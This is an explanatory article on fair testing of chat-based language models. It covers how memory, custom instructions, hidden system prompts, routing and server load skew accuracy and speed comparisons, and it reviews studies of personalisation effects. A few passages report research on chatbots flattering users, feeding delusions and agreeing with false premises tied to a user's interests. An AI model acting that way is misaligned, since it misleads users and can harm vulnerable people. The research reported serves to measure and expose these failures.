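# Fair comparison of chat-based language models: memory, personalisation and response times

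## What is tested when a chatbot is tested

A large language model is a program that takes text and produces likely next words. Most people use one through a chat product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, where they type a message and read a reply. They often compare models by asking two of these products the same questions and noting which answers are right and which arrive sooner. But the answers also depend on what each product has stored about the user and on the user's settings, and the waiting times depend on how busy the company's machines are. A fair comparison requires removing these influences or holding them equal, and reporting any that can't be controlled.

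A researcher ran into the problem while planning an experiment and asked about it on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Does ChatGPT retain information across new chats?* The plan was to have ChatGPT's Deep Research tool rate a number of research papers, have a second model (o4-mini) assign scores, and repeat the procedure several times to check whether the scores stayed consistent. This check only works if no run can draw on earlier ones. Otherwise, agreement among the runs is weak evidence of reliability, since the product may be repeating its earlier scores. The researcher asked whether clicking "New Chat" was enough, whether the Temporary Chat mode guaranteed isolation, and whether it would be safer to send the requests from a script instead of the app.

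On 10 April 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT's memory could now reference all of a user's past chats (Willison (2025), *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*). With memory on, a new chat could therefore start with material from the old ones.

Published studies face the same difficulty. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, had 15 volunteers fill in 11 psychological questionnaires and then put the same questionnaires to the chatbots they regularly used, each in a separate chat to limit interference. The apps had memory functions. A separate chat keeps one questionnaire out of the next one's conversation, but it doesn't by itself keep it out of memory. (Switching memory off would have had a cost here, because the study was partly about whether chatbots adapt to their users.)

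### How a model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark. In English a token is roughly four characters or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The model takes all the tokens so far and computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. A 300-word answer takes around 400 rounds of this. If $c$ is the text the model starts from and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of the answer, then

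$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The starting text $c$, called the context, includes the user's message, the earlier turns of the conversation and anything else the product adds. Chatting with a model doesn't change the model. Unless the company trains a new version, an earlier conversation can therefore affect a later answer only if something from it gets into $c$, which is how most problems with memory arise.

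Because the pick is random, two runs from an identical context can give different answers, so a single trial (one attempt at one question) is weak evidence about a model. The forum researcher also asked about "temperature", the setting that controls how random the pick is. Testers can't always change it. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, accepts no custom temperature.

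Many current models are reasoning models, which generate extra text, made of reasoning tokens, to work on the problem before giving the visible answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens, depending on the problem's difficulty. Users see at most a summary, but the servers still have to produce every token, and OpenAI bills for them as output. In OpenAI's sample response for developers, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens, about 86%, are reasoning tokens. Developers can set how much effort the model uses, and the default differs from model to model. Anyone who compares two reasoning models at their defaults is therefore also comparing two effort settings, which can affect accuracy and waiting time.

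### What the product adds

Software can reach a model without the chat product, through an API (application programming interface). The simplest API requests are stateless, meaning the model receives only what the request contains. To continue a conversation with these requests, the developer has to send the earlier messages again along with the new one. OpenAI's *Conversation state* shows this with a knock-knock joke, where the request for the last line includes all the earlier lines.

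*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from a user's message to the chatbot's answer into layers. The table summarises the layers most relevant here.

| Layer | Chat product | Plain API request |
|---|---|---|
| Company's instructions | Hidden system prompt | Usually none |
| User's context | Custom instructions, chat history, memory | Only what the developer sends |
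| Tools, such as web search | May start automatically | None unless requested |
| Choice of model | Depends on menu, plan and routing | Named in the request |
| Randomness and reasoning effort | Company's defaults | Often adjustable |
| Servers | Shared, with hidden scheduling | Similar, perhaps run under different rules |

The system prompt is a block of instructions that the company puts into the context before the user types anything. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps use one in every conversation, and updates to it don't apply to the API. Anthropic publishes one version, which is used in some chats with web search off. Chats with search on use unpublished versions, so a tester who leaves search on can't know the full context.

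Routing determines which model answers a message. When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ordinary chats in October 2026, paid plans got GPT-6 Sol while the Free and Go plans got GPT-6 Luna, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Two people who both "tested GPT-6" that month may have tested different models. The model can also change during a chat. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT routes each message separately and may switch models when a conversation turns to sensitive topics. ChatGPT also has an optional Auto setting that switches from a quick model to a reasoning one when a question looks complex, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection*.

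Usage limits are a bigger problem for a tester with a long list of questions. In March 2026 OpenAI made a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, the fallback for paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. Someone working through a few hundred questions could start with one model and finish with a weaker one.

Speed depends on the service at least as much as on the model. OpenAI sells the same model at several speeds. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the Fast tier runs up to 2.5 times as fast as the standard tier, and the Ultrafast tier up to 14 times as fast. Since September 2026, OpenAI's API has also had a separate error message for a temporarily overloaded model.

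API requests can also include earlier conversation. OpenAI lets developers keep a conversation going on its servers, and a script that does this carries earlier turns into later requests. The model behind an API name can change too. The name "chat-latest" points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, which OpenAI regularly changes. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI also fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna handled images, and advised customers who use images to run their evaluations again.

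### How far the product and the model differ

In March 2026, ChatGPT tended to give clickbait-like answers to ordinary questions, such as how to rake a yard. *Engagement bait is probably a system prompt phenomenon* reports asking GPT-5 models that question 450 times through the API, without a system prompt, and getting no such answers. On the website, they had appeared in several models at the same time, and for the raking question they stopped from one day to the next. A changed system prompt would explain all of this, though nobody outside OpenAI can check.

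Wang and colleagues made the broadest measurement. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same prompts to seven chat systems and to the closest matching API models, within seconds of each other, using nine sets of test questions. They turned off memory and chat history, used a fresh browser for each trial and opened a new chat for every question. They also disabled all tools except Gemini's web search, which cannot be turned off, so they instructed Gemini not to search.

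The API was still more accurate, by 3.4 percentage points on average, and the gap went the same way for all seven systems. Individual results varied widely. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous word refers to, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% in ChatGPT. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, GPT 5.3 Instant scored three points higher in ChatGPT. Rankings also changed on BBQ, a test for social bias, where GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in ChatGPT (90.8% to 93.9%).

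Stored memories can't explain this, since memory was off, but what does is less clear. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated copies of the system prompts to their API requests, the API's answers became about as inconsistent from run to run as the product's, but this barely changed the accuracy gap. Changing the randomness settings had no significant effect on accuracy. The researchers also couldn't confirm that each product and its API counterpart ran the same version of the model, so part of the gap may be a difference between models. That is a real weakness if the aim is to explain the gap, but it matters much less to someone choosing a chatbot, who gets the product's answers whatever the cause.

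The API does not always behave better than the chat product. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 long conversations in which a simulated user voiced delusions or conspiracy theories, and graded the chatbot's responses. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour, such as flattery and feeding the delusion, through the API as in the chat product. With ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the chat product showed more bad behaviour. They also tested one API model twice, two months apart, and its behaviour reversed.

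If the forum researcher uses a script, stateless requests would make the runs independent. But the researcher would then be testing something a little different from ChatGPT, and the ratings might not match those ChatGPT gives.

### Confounders

A confounder is something that varies along with what is being compared and can produce the observed difference. Keeping confounders out of a chatbot comparison takes two precautions. The trials have to be independent, so that no trial influences a later one (an effect called carry-over). The conditions also have to be comparable, so that each model gets the same questions with equivalent settings and at similar times.

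A test can treat models equally without having independent trials, or have independent trials without treating models equally. If a tester asks each model all the questions in one long chat, the models are treated alike, but each model has its earlier answers in context for every question after the first. If the tester sends every question as a stateless request but sets one model to high effort and the other to low, the trials are independent but the comparison is unfair. Carry-over is sometimes intended. In one condition of *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), each new prompt deliberately included the model's own earlier trials. The study's reporting checklist includes both the access route and whether the model worked in one ongoing chat or in separate calls.

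In an invented example, tester A puts 200 questions to model X on a busy weekday evening. A has used the account for two years, and its memory includes a note that A likes short answers without any working. Tester B puts the same questions to model Y at six on a Sunday morning, from a new account with nothing stored.

| | Model X (tester A) | Model Y (tester B) |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Two years of memories | Clean |
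| Time | Busy evening | Quiet morning |
| Correct answers | 154 of 200 (77%) | 174 of 200 (87%) |
| Median response time | 26 seconds | 15 seconds |

The testers conclude that Y is more accurate and faster, but their results don't justify either conclusion. If the note about short answers made X skip steps and lowered its score by 12 points, X would have scored 89% on a clean account and beaten Y. But the note may have had no effect, and Y may really be more accurate. The results fit both explanations equally well. Similarly, if the evening rush doubled every waiting time, X would have needed 13 seconds on Sunday morning, less than Y. With 2,000 questions instead of 200, the testers would measure the differences more precisely but still couldn't explain them.

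Fixing one confounder doesn't fix the other. If A switches memory off, the accuracy comparison gets better, but the response times still come from different hours. Each confounder can affect both results. A note that asks for short answers also cuts the number of tokens, which makes X look faster. If A's long session reaches a usage limit and a smaller model takes over, accuracy suffers too. The testers can claim only that X got 77% in A's account that evening and Y got 87% in B's that morning.

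### Three different questions

People who ask which chatbot is better may want to know what the model can do, what the product gives a typical user, or how fast the service is today, and each of these questions needs its own test.

Stateless API requests are the natural choice for testing what a model can do, with a dated model version where one exists, a stated effort setting and several trials per question. Memory and hidden system prompts are confounders in such a test. The result applies to the model as configured, and the differences between the API and the app are a good reason not to treat it as a score for the app.

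A test of what a typical user gets should measure the effects of memory and settings, so a clean account is unsuitable. One person's account can't represent everyone's either. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, call a test with stateless requests an offline evaluation and a test through users' own personalised accounts a field evaluation. For their field evaluation, they recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste prepared questions into their own accounts and send back the answers. This method is slow and expensive, and participants would tolerate only about 13 prompts.

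A chatbot service's speed depends on the company's machines as well as its model, so measurements go out of date quickly. Measuring it requires repeated timings and a record of the date, hour, plan and speed tier. The tester also has to decide when to stop timing. Since October 2026, GPT-6 in ChatGPT can start answering while it is still thinking and add more later, so the first words can appear well before the answer is complete.

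## How stored context enters a new chat and how to switch it off

A chat product builds the context for a new chat from several stores, some written by the user and others filled automatically by the product. The companies don't publish the complete layout of this context, but their help pages describe most of what goes into it.

### What goes in before the question

The company's system prompt, which users mostly can't see, goes into every chat.

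Custom instructions are the user's own equivalent, text such as "I teach chemistry, use metric units" that ChatGPT adds to every regular chat while the feature is on. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, Free and Go users can save up to 1,500 characters, and users on other plans up to 5,000. At four characters per token, 5,000 characters add about 1,250 tokens before a question that may have only 20. The user can read and edit the text at any time. OpenAI states that changes take effect immediately in all chats, including existing ones, but later on the same page it says they apply only to future conversations, so anyone who edits the text during a test should open a new chat afterwards.

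The personality setting also applies to all chats. ChatGPT has a default style and six others (Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical), and OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes further controls for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji. OpenAI says the personality doesn't change what ChatGPT can do. However, it can change the length of its answers. In OpenAI's sample answers to "Do ants farm fungi?", the Professional one is more than three times as long as the Efficient one. A saved memory, such as a request for serious replies, can weaken the chosen personality, so two accounts with the same setting may still get answers in different styles.

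ChatGPT stores saved memories as short notes about the user, separate from the chats they came from. The user can read and delete each one. Material from past chats is harder to inspect, because ChatGPT automatically selects what to extract and changes it over time. In OpenAI's example, if a user once mentioned liking Thai food, ChatGPT may take that into account the next time they ask what to have for lunch.

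Many products also have projects, which group chats and files on one subject but don't necessarily keep their memory separate. In Claude, a chat inside a project uses both the project's memory and the user's general memory, and chats outside the project can refer to what it stored. To separate them, users have to turn off "Use account memory" on the project's page, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. ChatGPT has offered a "project-only memory" since August 2025.

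Connected accounts can supply emails, documents, photos and search history. The user can open all of these but can't always tell which ones the product used for an answer. Business accounts may also include a profile. According to Google's *Configure personalization and memory*, Gemini Enterprise stores a user's name, role and industry, and infers their location and preferred style from recent conversations.

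Some details enter a new chat without the user typing them. Gemini always collects a location, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). By default this is a general area based on the user's IP address, or the home or work address in their Google Account. Two testers in different cities can therefore get different answers to the same question, even if neither has any stored memories.

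Instructions and personality apply throughout, but ChatGPT uses memory selectively. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT doesn't search the user's history for every response, and looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve the answer. So in a test of 200 questions, some may get personal context and others none. ChatGPT may also use remembered details to word a web search, which changes the pages the model reads, even if those details never appear in the answer.

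### ChatGPT's memory from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of users in February 2024. ChatGPT saved notes when the user asked it to, or when it picked up a detail itself. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) describes a parent who mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish. When the parent later asks for help with a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat. From September 2024, ChatGPT displayed "Memory updated" when it changed the notes. This design was fairly easy to control because a tester could read all the notes and clear them.

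The update of 10 April 2025 let ChatGPT also draw on information it had gathered from all of a user's past chats, but users could not see a list of that information. In June 2025, free users got a lighter version that covered recent conversations. From then on, the user's plan affected how far back the memory went.

Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, noticed the change when he gave ChatGPT a photo of his dog and asked for a pelican costume. ChatGPT added the costume, but it also put a large sign he hadn't asked for behind the dog, reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where he lives. When he asked about the sign, ChatGPT replied that it suited the setting and that he had mentioned being in the town before.

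The same feature spoiled Willison's test of whether the model o3 could work out where a photo was taken. He was using an ambiguous picture of his neighbourhood when he realised that the model could get the town from his earlier chats, so he had to start again. If he hadn't noticed, a correct answer would have looked like evidence that o3 could locate the photo from the image alone.

Willison's main complaint was that he had lost control of the context. He could browse and delete the old notes, but not the new material. An investigation by Johann Rehberger indicated that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of old chats and put it into every new one, rather than searching them when needed, as Willison had first guessed. Willison got ChatGPT to print his summary. It described his programming work, his cooking and his fondness for pelicans, and ended with technical data: his country, phone model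 and plan, the age of his account in weeks, the local hour, his average message length, and the share of his chats with each model.

For repeated trials, the technical data may be the most awkward part. If the local hour is in the context, the same question at six and at seven o'clock gives the model two different inputs. A long test session also changes the average message length. Such details probably make little difference to a chemistry answer, but it's wrong to call the trials identical. (The printout came from the model itself, so it may contain errors, and it shows the design of 2025.)

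OpenAI introduced another design in June 2026. A background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" builds memories from the chat history. OpenAI compares the saved memories of 2024, the saved memories plus a first version of dreaming in 2025, and the third version of dreaming in 2026. According to an OpenAI statement quoted by Thurrott, the saved memories had often gone stale or contradicted one another. The new system updates memories as time passes.

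Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* gives OpenAI's internal test results for the two most recent memory designs. Recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, adherence to the user's preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. Better memory is a stronger confounder because it brings old material into new chats more reliably, so studies from 2025 may understate its current effect.

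The new design restores some of the control that Willison missed. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT has stored, and a "Sources" list may appear below an answer that drew on personal context. But OpenAI warns that the summary can omit details that ChatGPT may still use, and that Sources may not show everything that shaped an answer. Some users can switch back to the older list of saved memories, so two people testing ChatGPT on the same day may be using different memory systems.

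One of Willison's remedies may no longer work. In 2025 he found that archiving a conversation would keep it from influencing later ones, but OpenAI's current help page lists archived chats among the places where users must delete a fact to remove it.

### What each switch stops

The table gives the main controls for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Work, an assistant from the French company Mistral. It draws on the help pages already named and on OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, Mistral's *Set custom instructions*, Google's *Use Gemini Apps* and Google's page on Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini use past chats and connected apps. Many of these pages have no fixed date (OpenAI's show only how many days ago they were updated), so a tester should save copies.

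| Control | What it stops | What it leaves on | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: Memory off | Using and creating memories | Custom instructions, personality, old chats | OpenAI, late 2026 |
| ChatGPT: Reference chat history off | Using past chats | Saved memories, custom instructions | OpenAI, late 2026 |
| ChatGPT: Enable customization off | Custom instructions | Memory, which has its own switch | OpenAI, undated |
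| ChatGPT: temporary chat, Personalized | Creating memories | Existing memories, custom instructions, plugins | OpenAI, late 2026 |
| ChatGPT: temporary chat, Unpersonalized | Memory, custom instructions, plugins | Limited safety context | OpenAI, late 2026 |
| Claude: Pause memory | Using and creating memories | Stored memories (unused), search of past chats | Anthropic, autumn 2026 |
| Claude: Search and reference chats off | Searching past chats | Memory | Anthropic, autumn 2026 |
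| Claude: Memory off for one chat | Memory and chat search in that chat | The chat stays in the history, where other chats can find it | Anthropic, autumn 2026 |
| Claude: incognito chat | Using and creating memories | Personal preferences and styles | Anthropic, undated |
| Gemini: Memory off | Using past chats | Saved instructions, location | Google, October 2026 |
| Gemini: Personal Intelligence off for one chat | Past chats, instructions, connected apps | Earlier turns of that chat; later chats can still use it | Google, early 2026 |
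| Gemini: temporary chat | Personalised answers, Gems, connected apps | Location | Google, undated |
| Mistral Work: instructions box empty, tone reset | Standing instructions and tone | Any other stored context | Mistral, undated |

Whether a temporary chat applies custom instructions depends on the product. In ChatGPT, users choose Personalized or Unpersonalized from a menu before the first message and can't change the choice later. Only Unpersonalized leaves out the custom instructions. The menu arrived at the end of August 2026. OpenAI's release notes listed it for the Plus, Pro and Business plans, but Notebookcheck also found it on a free account in Germany on 29 August.

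Temporary chats used to ignore memory but follow custom instructions, and OpenAI's *Temporary Chats on the ChatGPT macOS app* still describes them that way. Older advice to "just use a temporary chat" is no longer safe, because the Personalized version reads existing memories. OpenAI doesn't mention the personality setting among the things that Unpersonalized removes, so it makes sense to set it to Default first.

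In Claude, the user's personal preferences and styles remain available in incognito chats, so the tester has to clear them separately. Anthropic says that Claude won't use its memory in an incognito chat and that later searches won't find the chat. It doesn't clearly rule out Claude searching older chats from an incognito one, so the tester should turn off chat search too. Gemini doesn't personalise responses in temporary chats. This probably means it ignores saved instructions, since Google treats them as a form of personalisation elsewhere, but Google doesn't mention them on its page about temporary chats.

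These private modes can also remove tools. For users who have the new version of Claude, an incognito chat opens in the previous version, where Claude can't create files or run code. On a set of statistics questions, losing those tools could affect the results more than memory would. Turning off memory for a single chat avoids this problem. The chat stays in the history, but if every trial starts with memory off, Claude can't search the other trials.

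The researcher on OpenAI's forum who wanted independent ratings of the same papers could now use a new Unpersonalized temporary chat for each run. The researcher should not save these chats, because saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular one, which ChatGPT may then use to personalise later answers.

Deleting conversations is less reliable than switching memory off. When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, a saved memory made from it can remain, so the user has to delete both. Claude's current memory works the same way. Its older design, which Anthropic described alongside the new one earlier in 2026, rebuilt a summary every 24 hours and dropped deleted conversations from it. A tester who still expects this and deletes only the conversations would leave memories behind. Google advises Gemini users to delete a past chat to stop its use, but if the information is also in a connected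 app, they have to disconnect the app as well.

After a ChatGPT user turns off "Reference chat history", OpenAI schedules the information it derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days. In the forum thread *Understanding How ChatGPT Handles Context Across Conversations*, one user reported that ChatGPT could still give personal details after they had erased all chats and memories, turned memory off, logged out and in, and turned memory on again. Another user suspected a hidden profile that customers can't erase, and a third attributed such effects to the ordinary settings. Nobody posted evidence that could settle which explanation was right. Delayed deletion would also explain the report, so a tester should leave memory off for the whole test instead of clearing it and turning it back on.

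If someone turns ChatGPT's Memory back on after a test, it may create memories from any chats still in the history, which can include the test itself. Claude's memory doesn't include conversations held while it was paused.

Users cannot switch off one way ChatGPT uses earlier chats. In rare, high-risk situations, it may draw on limited safety-relevant context from them even when memory and personalisation are off. This hardly matters for trivia questions, but it could matter a great deal in a study that simulates users in a crisis, because it creates the situations where the exception applies. Using a separate account for each simulated user would be safer there.

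### Planting a fact to check the switches

A tester can check whether a memory switch works by mentioning a harmless fact in one chat and seeing whether it comes up in a new one. The fact should be one a model is unlikely to guess, such as "my neighbour's tortoise is called Quillbert".

The tester first asks the product to remember an invented fact. Saved notes and past chats can have separate switches, so the tester also mentions a second invented fact in a different chat, without asking the product to store it. Custom instructions need their own marker, such as an instruction to end every answer with the word "saffron".

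With memory still on, the tester then opens a new chat and asks for the tortoise's name. The check needs this step because a product that never stored the name will also fail to give it with memory off, which would make a broken switch look like a working one. Some products need time to update, so it may be worth waiting a day before concluding that the name wasn't stored.

Next, the tester turns memory off and asks again in several new chats. The question must not contain the name "Quillbert", because that would put it in the context. If the name appears in an answer anyway, something from the earlier chats is still reaching the model. Afterwards, the tester deletes the "saffron" instruction, the planted facts and the chats that contain them, so that they don't affect the real test.

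If the name doesn't appear, the result is harder to interpret. Suppose the switch is broken, and each question has a probability $p$ of bringing out the fact. The probability that $k$ independent questions all fail to bring it out is

$$(1-p)^k$$

For a direct question, $p$ may be high. With $p = 0.8$, a broken switch would go unnoticed in three questions only 0.8% of the time. An indirect question, such as a request for pet names, might have a $p$ of 0.1, and the leak would then go unnoticed in ten questions 35% of the time. The questions may also not be independent, because the product could include or omit the same stored context each time.

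Even a convincing result applies only to the planted fact. ChatGPT may leave the tortoise out of the context because it is irrelevant to the question, yet include a note that the user prefers short answers. That note could shorten every answer in the test without being mentioned in any of them. The model may also have the planted fact in its context and not mention it. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes this more likely because it reduces references to the information without deleting the source.

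Users can't reliably find out whether a chatbot used stored context by asking it. According to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026), Gemini users can ask whether an answer used information from past chats, but the reply is also generated and may be wrong. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* warns that the label for answers based on saved information is sometimes wrong too.

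Comparing answers is more informative. In Tom's Guide's *I turned off Gemini Personal Intelligence for a week*, a journalist describes asking her personal account for a chicken recipe and getting an answer that mentioned her upcoming book fair. She only realised how much her stored details were affecting the answers when she compared them with those from her work account, which had the feature off. This is one person's experience, and the two accounts may have differed in other ways. A tester can make the comparison more carefully by asking the product the real test questions many times with memory on and off, then comparing the accuracy and length of the answers. This can reveal an influence that the model never mentions.

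### A clean account or the API

A new account avoids most of this trouble because it has no old chats, memories or instructions, and the tester still gets the real product. But the first trial can affect the second unless the tester turns memory off before asking the first question. Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans. Gemini's use of past chats is also on by default, even for people who choose "Not now" when Google offers them Personal Intelligence, according to Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*.

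The new account also needs the right plan, because free and paid users may get different models. On company accounts, Claude's memory is on by default for each member in most organisations created since 31 October 2026, and off by default in older ones. Two employees who never changed the setting can therefore be testing under different conditions.

Signing out is easier than opening an account. In OpenAI's web browser, an incognito window signs the user out of ChatGPT, so chats create no memories and use no custom instructions. Signing out of Gemini has a serious drawback for anyone comparing models, because only signed-in users can choose which model answers. Signed-out users also can't upload files.

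With stateless API requests, the tester writes the whole context and can keep a copy of it. OpenAI has no API version of custom instructions and advises developers to put similar text into a system message. The tester can therefore test the effect of a single note by sending each question once with "the user prefers short answers" in the system message and once without it, keeping the rest of the request the same. ChatGPT may word or place such a note differently, so the size of the effect in the app could differ.

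The API therefore suits tests of a model's ability, and a clean account with memory off suits tests of the product without personal context.

Neither a clean account nor the API guarantees that the product stays the same between tests. A clean account gets whatever system prompt and routing the company uses that day. API requests avoid both, so they can't show how either affects the app's answers. A company can also change the model behind a name, which can affect both methods. In October 2026, OpenAI kept the name GPT-6 Pro in ChatGPT but made its responses faster and enabled it to split a task among several agents.

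Such changes often arrive in stages. OpenAI released GPT-6 Pro's update gradually to eligible users, and its *Release notes* (2026) describe a similar rollout that month for GPT-6.1 Terra, another new model. Two clean accounts opened on the same afternoon may therefore have different versions of the product.

Memory features can change just as quietly. Google gave Gemini Live, its voice mode, access to past chats in 2026, and 9to5Google found the news on a support page (*Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info*, 2026). According to Android Authority, the feature came on automatically for people who already used Personal Intelligence. A tester who checked Gemini Live's memory in early May and finished the voice trials in late June could have had it on for part of the test. Checking the settings and running the planted-fact check at both the start and end of a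 test can help reveal such a change. Running the same questions through two or three clean accounts also helps, because a change released in stages may show up as a difference between them.

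## How much memory and personalisation change results

In studies so far, stored context has changed recommendations, tone and agreement with the user more consistently than it has changed scores on questions with a right answer. But one model's score on such questions fell by about 20 percentage points after it received a user's profile, while other models' scores stayed the same or improved.

### Eight hundred users and their own accounts

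Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 800 people for the field evaluation in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All were in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Participants logged in to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts, pasted 13 prompts into new chats and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers also used the API to send the prompts repeatedly to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the models they had told participants to use.

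Nine of the prompts each asked for five recommendations, on subjects such as films, restaurants and haircuts. On the question of which companies the user might like, Tesla appeared in 93% of the API's answers and Patagonia in 91%, compared with 35% and 37% of the answers in users' accounts. The answers in users' accounts were more varied on all nine questions, by all three of the study's measures of variety.

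Memory explains an unknown share of this gap. The chat products also add system prompts and, in Gemini's case, a location, which alone can change restaurant recommendations. The survey may also have made the ChatGPT accounts more personalised than usual, because participants were told to check that memory was on and invited to fill in their custom instructions.

Copying was another source of error. For three of the questions, the researchers asked ChatGPT users for links to their chats and checked 50 of these by hand. Only 32 were usable: 27 contained a proper answer to the right question, one had the wrong content, and four included earlier conversation, although the instructions said to start a new chat each time. In those four, the model had more input than the question and the stored context. About half of the 1,606 people who started the survey dropped out. Some didn't want to log in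 or create an account, and others found the chatbots too slow.

The study also tried a cheaper substitute for real users. Wang, Ho and Koyejo built simulated users, which they call sock puppets, by adding text to the API requests:

- The history version added a random conversation from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations.
- The retrieval version added a WildChat conversation close in meaning to the question.
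- The profile version added a description of a person, such as a mayor working on public health, and five random sentences, such as "I have eight grandchildren."

The profiles produced the most varied recommendations of the three, and tended to produce more variety than the real accounts. A tester who relies on such vivid profiles could therefore overstate how much personalisation changes answers for ordinary users, many of whom may have little information stored.

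### Questions with a right answer

The field evidence on accuracy is limited. Only four of the 13 prompts came from standard tests: two medical questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and two from ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. The researchers chose questions on which the API's answers already varied. On one of the medical questions, users' accounts gave all four possible answers. This shows that answers that already vary through the API can vary more in real accounts, but the results can't show how much accuracy a typical user gains or loses.

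For a broader test, Wang, Ho and Koyejo put 514 MMLU questions to both models with ten simulated users of each kind. Scores varied more between simulated users with histories or profiles than between repeated plain API runs. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored consistently lower with these simulated users than in any plain run. For GPT-4o mini, the histories produced at least one answer that ten plain runs had not given on 23% of the questions. (Another ten plain runs would also have produced some new answers, so the histories aren't responsible for all of these.)

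The researchers compared this spread with a public leaderboard, HELM Lite. The top two models there, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3, were 0.6 percentage points apart on the same 514 questions (about 3 questions), and the first and fifth were 3.7 points apart (about 19 questions). The spread between simulated users was similar to the larger gap, so the researchers concluded that personalisation could completely reorder the rankings. But that only follows if models react differently to the same profile. If a profile lowered every model's score by three points, the order would stay the same. The study measured two models, both now old, so it doesn't establish whether personalisation would reorder the rankings.

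Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, provide better evidence on that point. They tested 15 models' emotional understanding with short scenarios about other people. In one, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will get a promotion, and the model has to choose what he most likely feels (joy, according to the test). The user's background should not affect the answer. The researchers had annotators look for scenarios where it might, and removed nine of the 42. They ran the test both without a profile and with profiles of 30 invented users, each in an advantaged version (wealthy and well connected) and a disadvantaged one.

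| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.8% | 83.3% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.8% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6% | 69.9% | 69.5% |

Adding a profile changed the rankings. Llama 3.2 90B was 12 points ahead of Qwen3 4B, a much smaller model, without a profile and 10 to 13 points behind it with one. The same reversal appears in the results for the full set of 42 scenarios. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also fell behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but this is weaker evidence that profiles change rankings, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was ahead on the full set even without a profile.

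Fang and colleagues found statistically significant changes in 11 of the 15 models, though some were tiny. DeepSeek-V3, for example, went from 69.7% to 69.0% with the advantaged profiles. With only 33 scenarios, a single answer accounts for about three percentage points, so the test is better for showing that models react differently than for measuring how much each one reacts.

The models' written reasoning suggests why they differ. When the models answered wrongly with an advantaged profile, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning drew on irrelevant details about the user in 93% of cases, compared with 2% for GPT-OSS 20B. Ignoring the profile would explain why GPT-OSS 20B didn't get worse, but not why it improved by six points.

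The form of the stored context may matter too. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in four conditions: no stored context, a profile, memories retrieved from earlier chats, and both together. Profiles reduced accuracy the most on questions adapted from standard benchmarks.

Much larger drops occur when a question contains a mistake that fits the user's interests. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, wrote 100 such questions using the profiles of 20 people from a set of long conversations, and scored how well each model resisted the mistake, out of 100. GPT-4o mini scored 81 without memory and between 38 and 44 with four different memory systems. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 89 to between 56 and 62. These are losses of factual accuracy, but on questions that, unlike a plain chemistry question,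 encourage the model to agree with something false.

Memory can affect a model's reasoning without making its answer wrong. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the written reasoning of four models on open-ended questions, with and without stored details such as the user's age or occupation. These details changed the reasoning more than meaningless changes to the prompt did, even where the final answers remained plausible.

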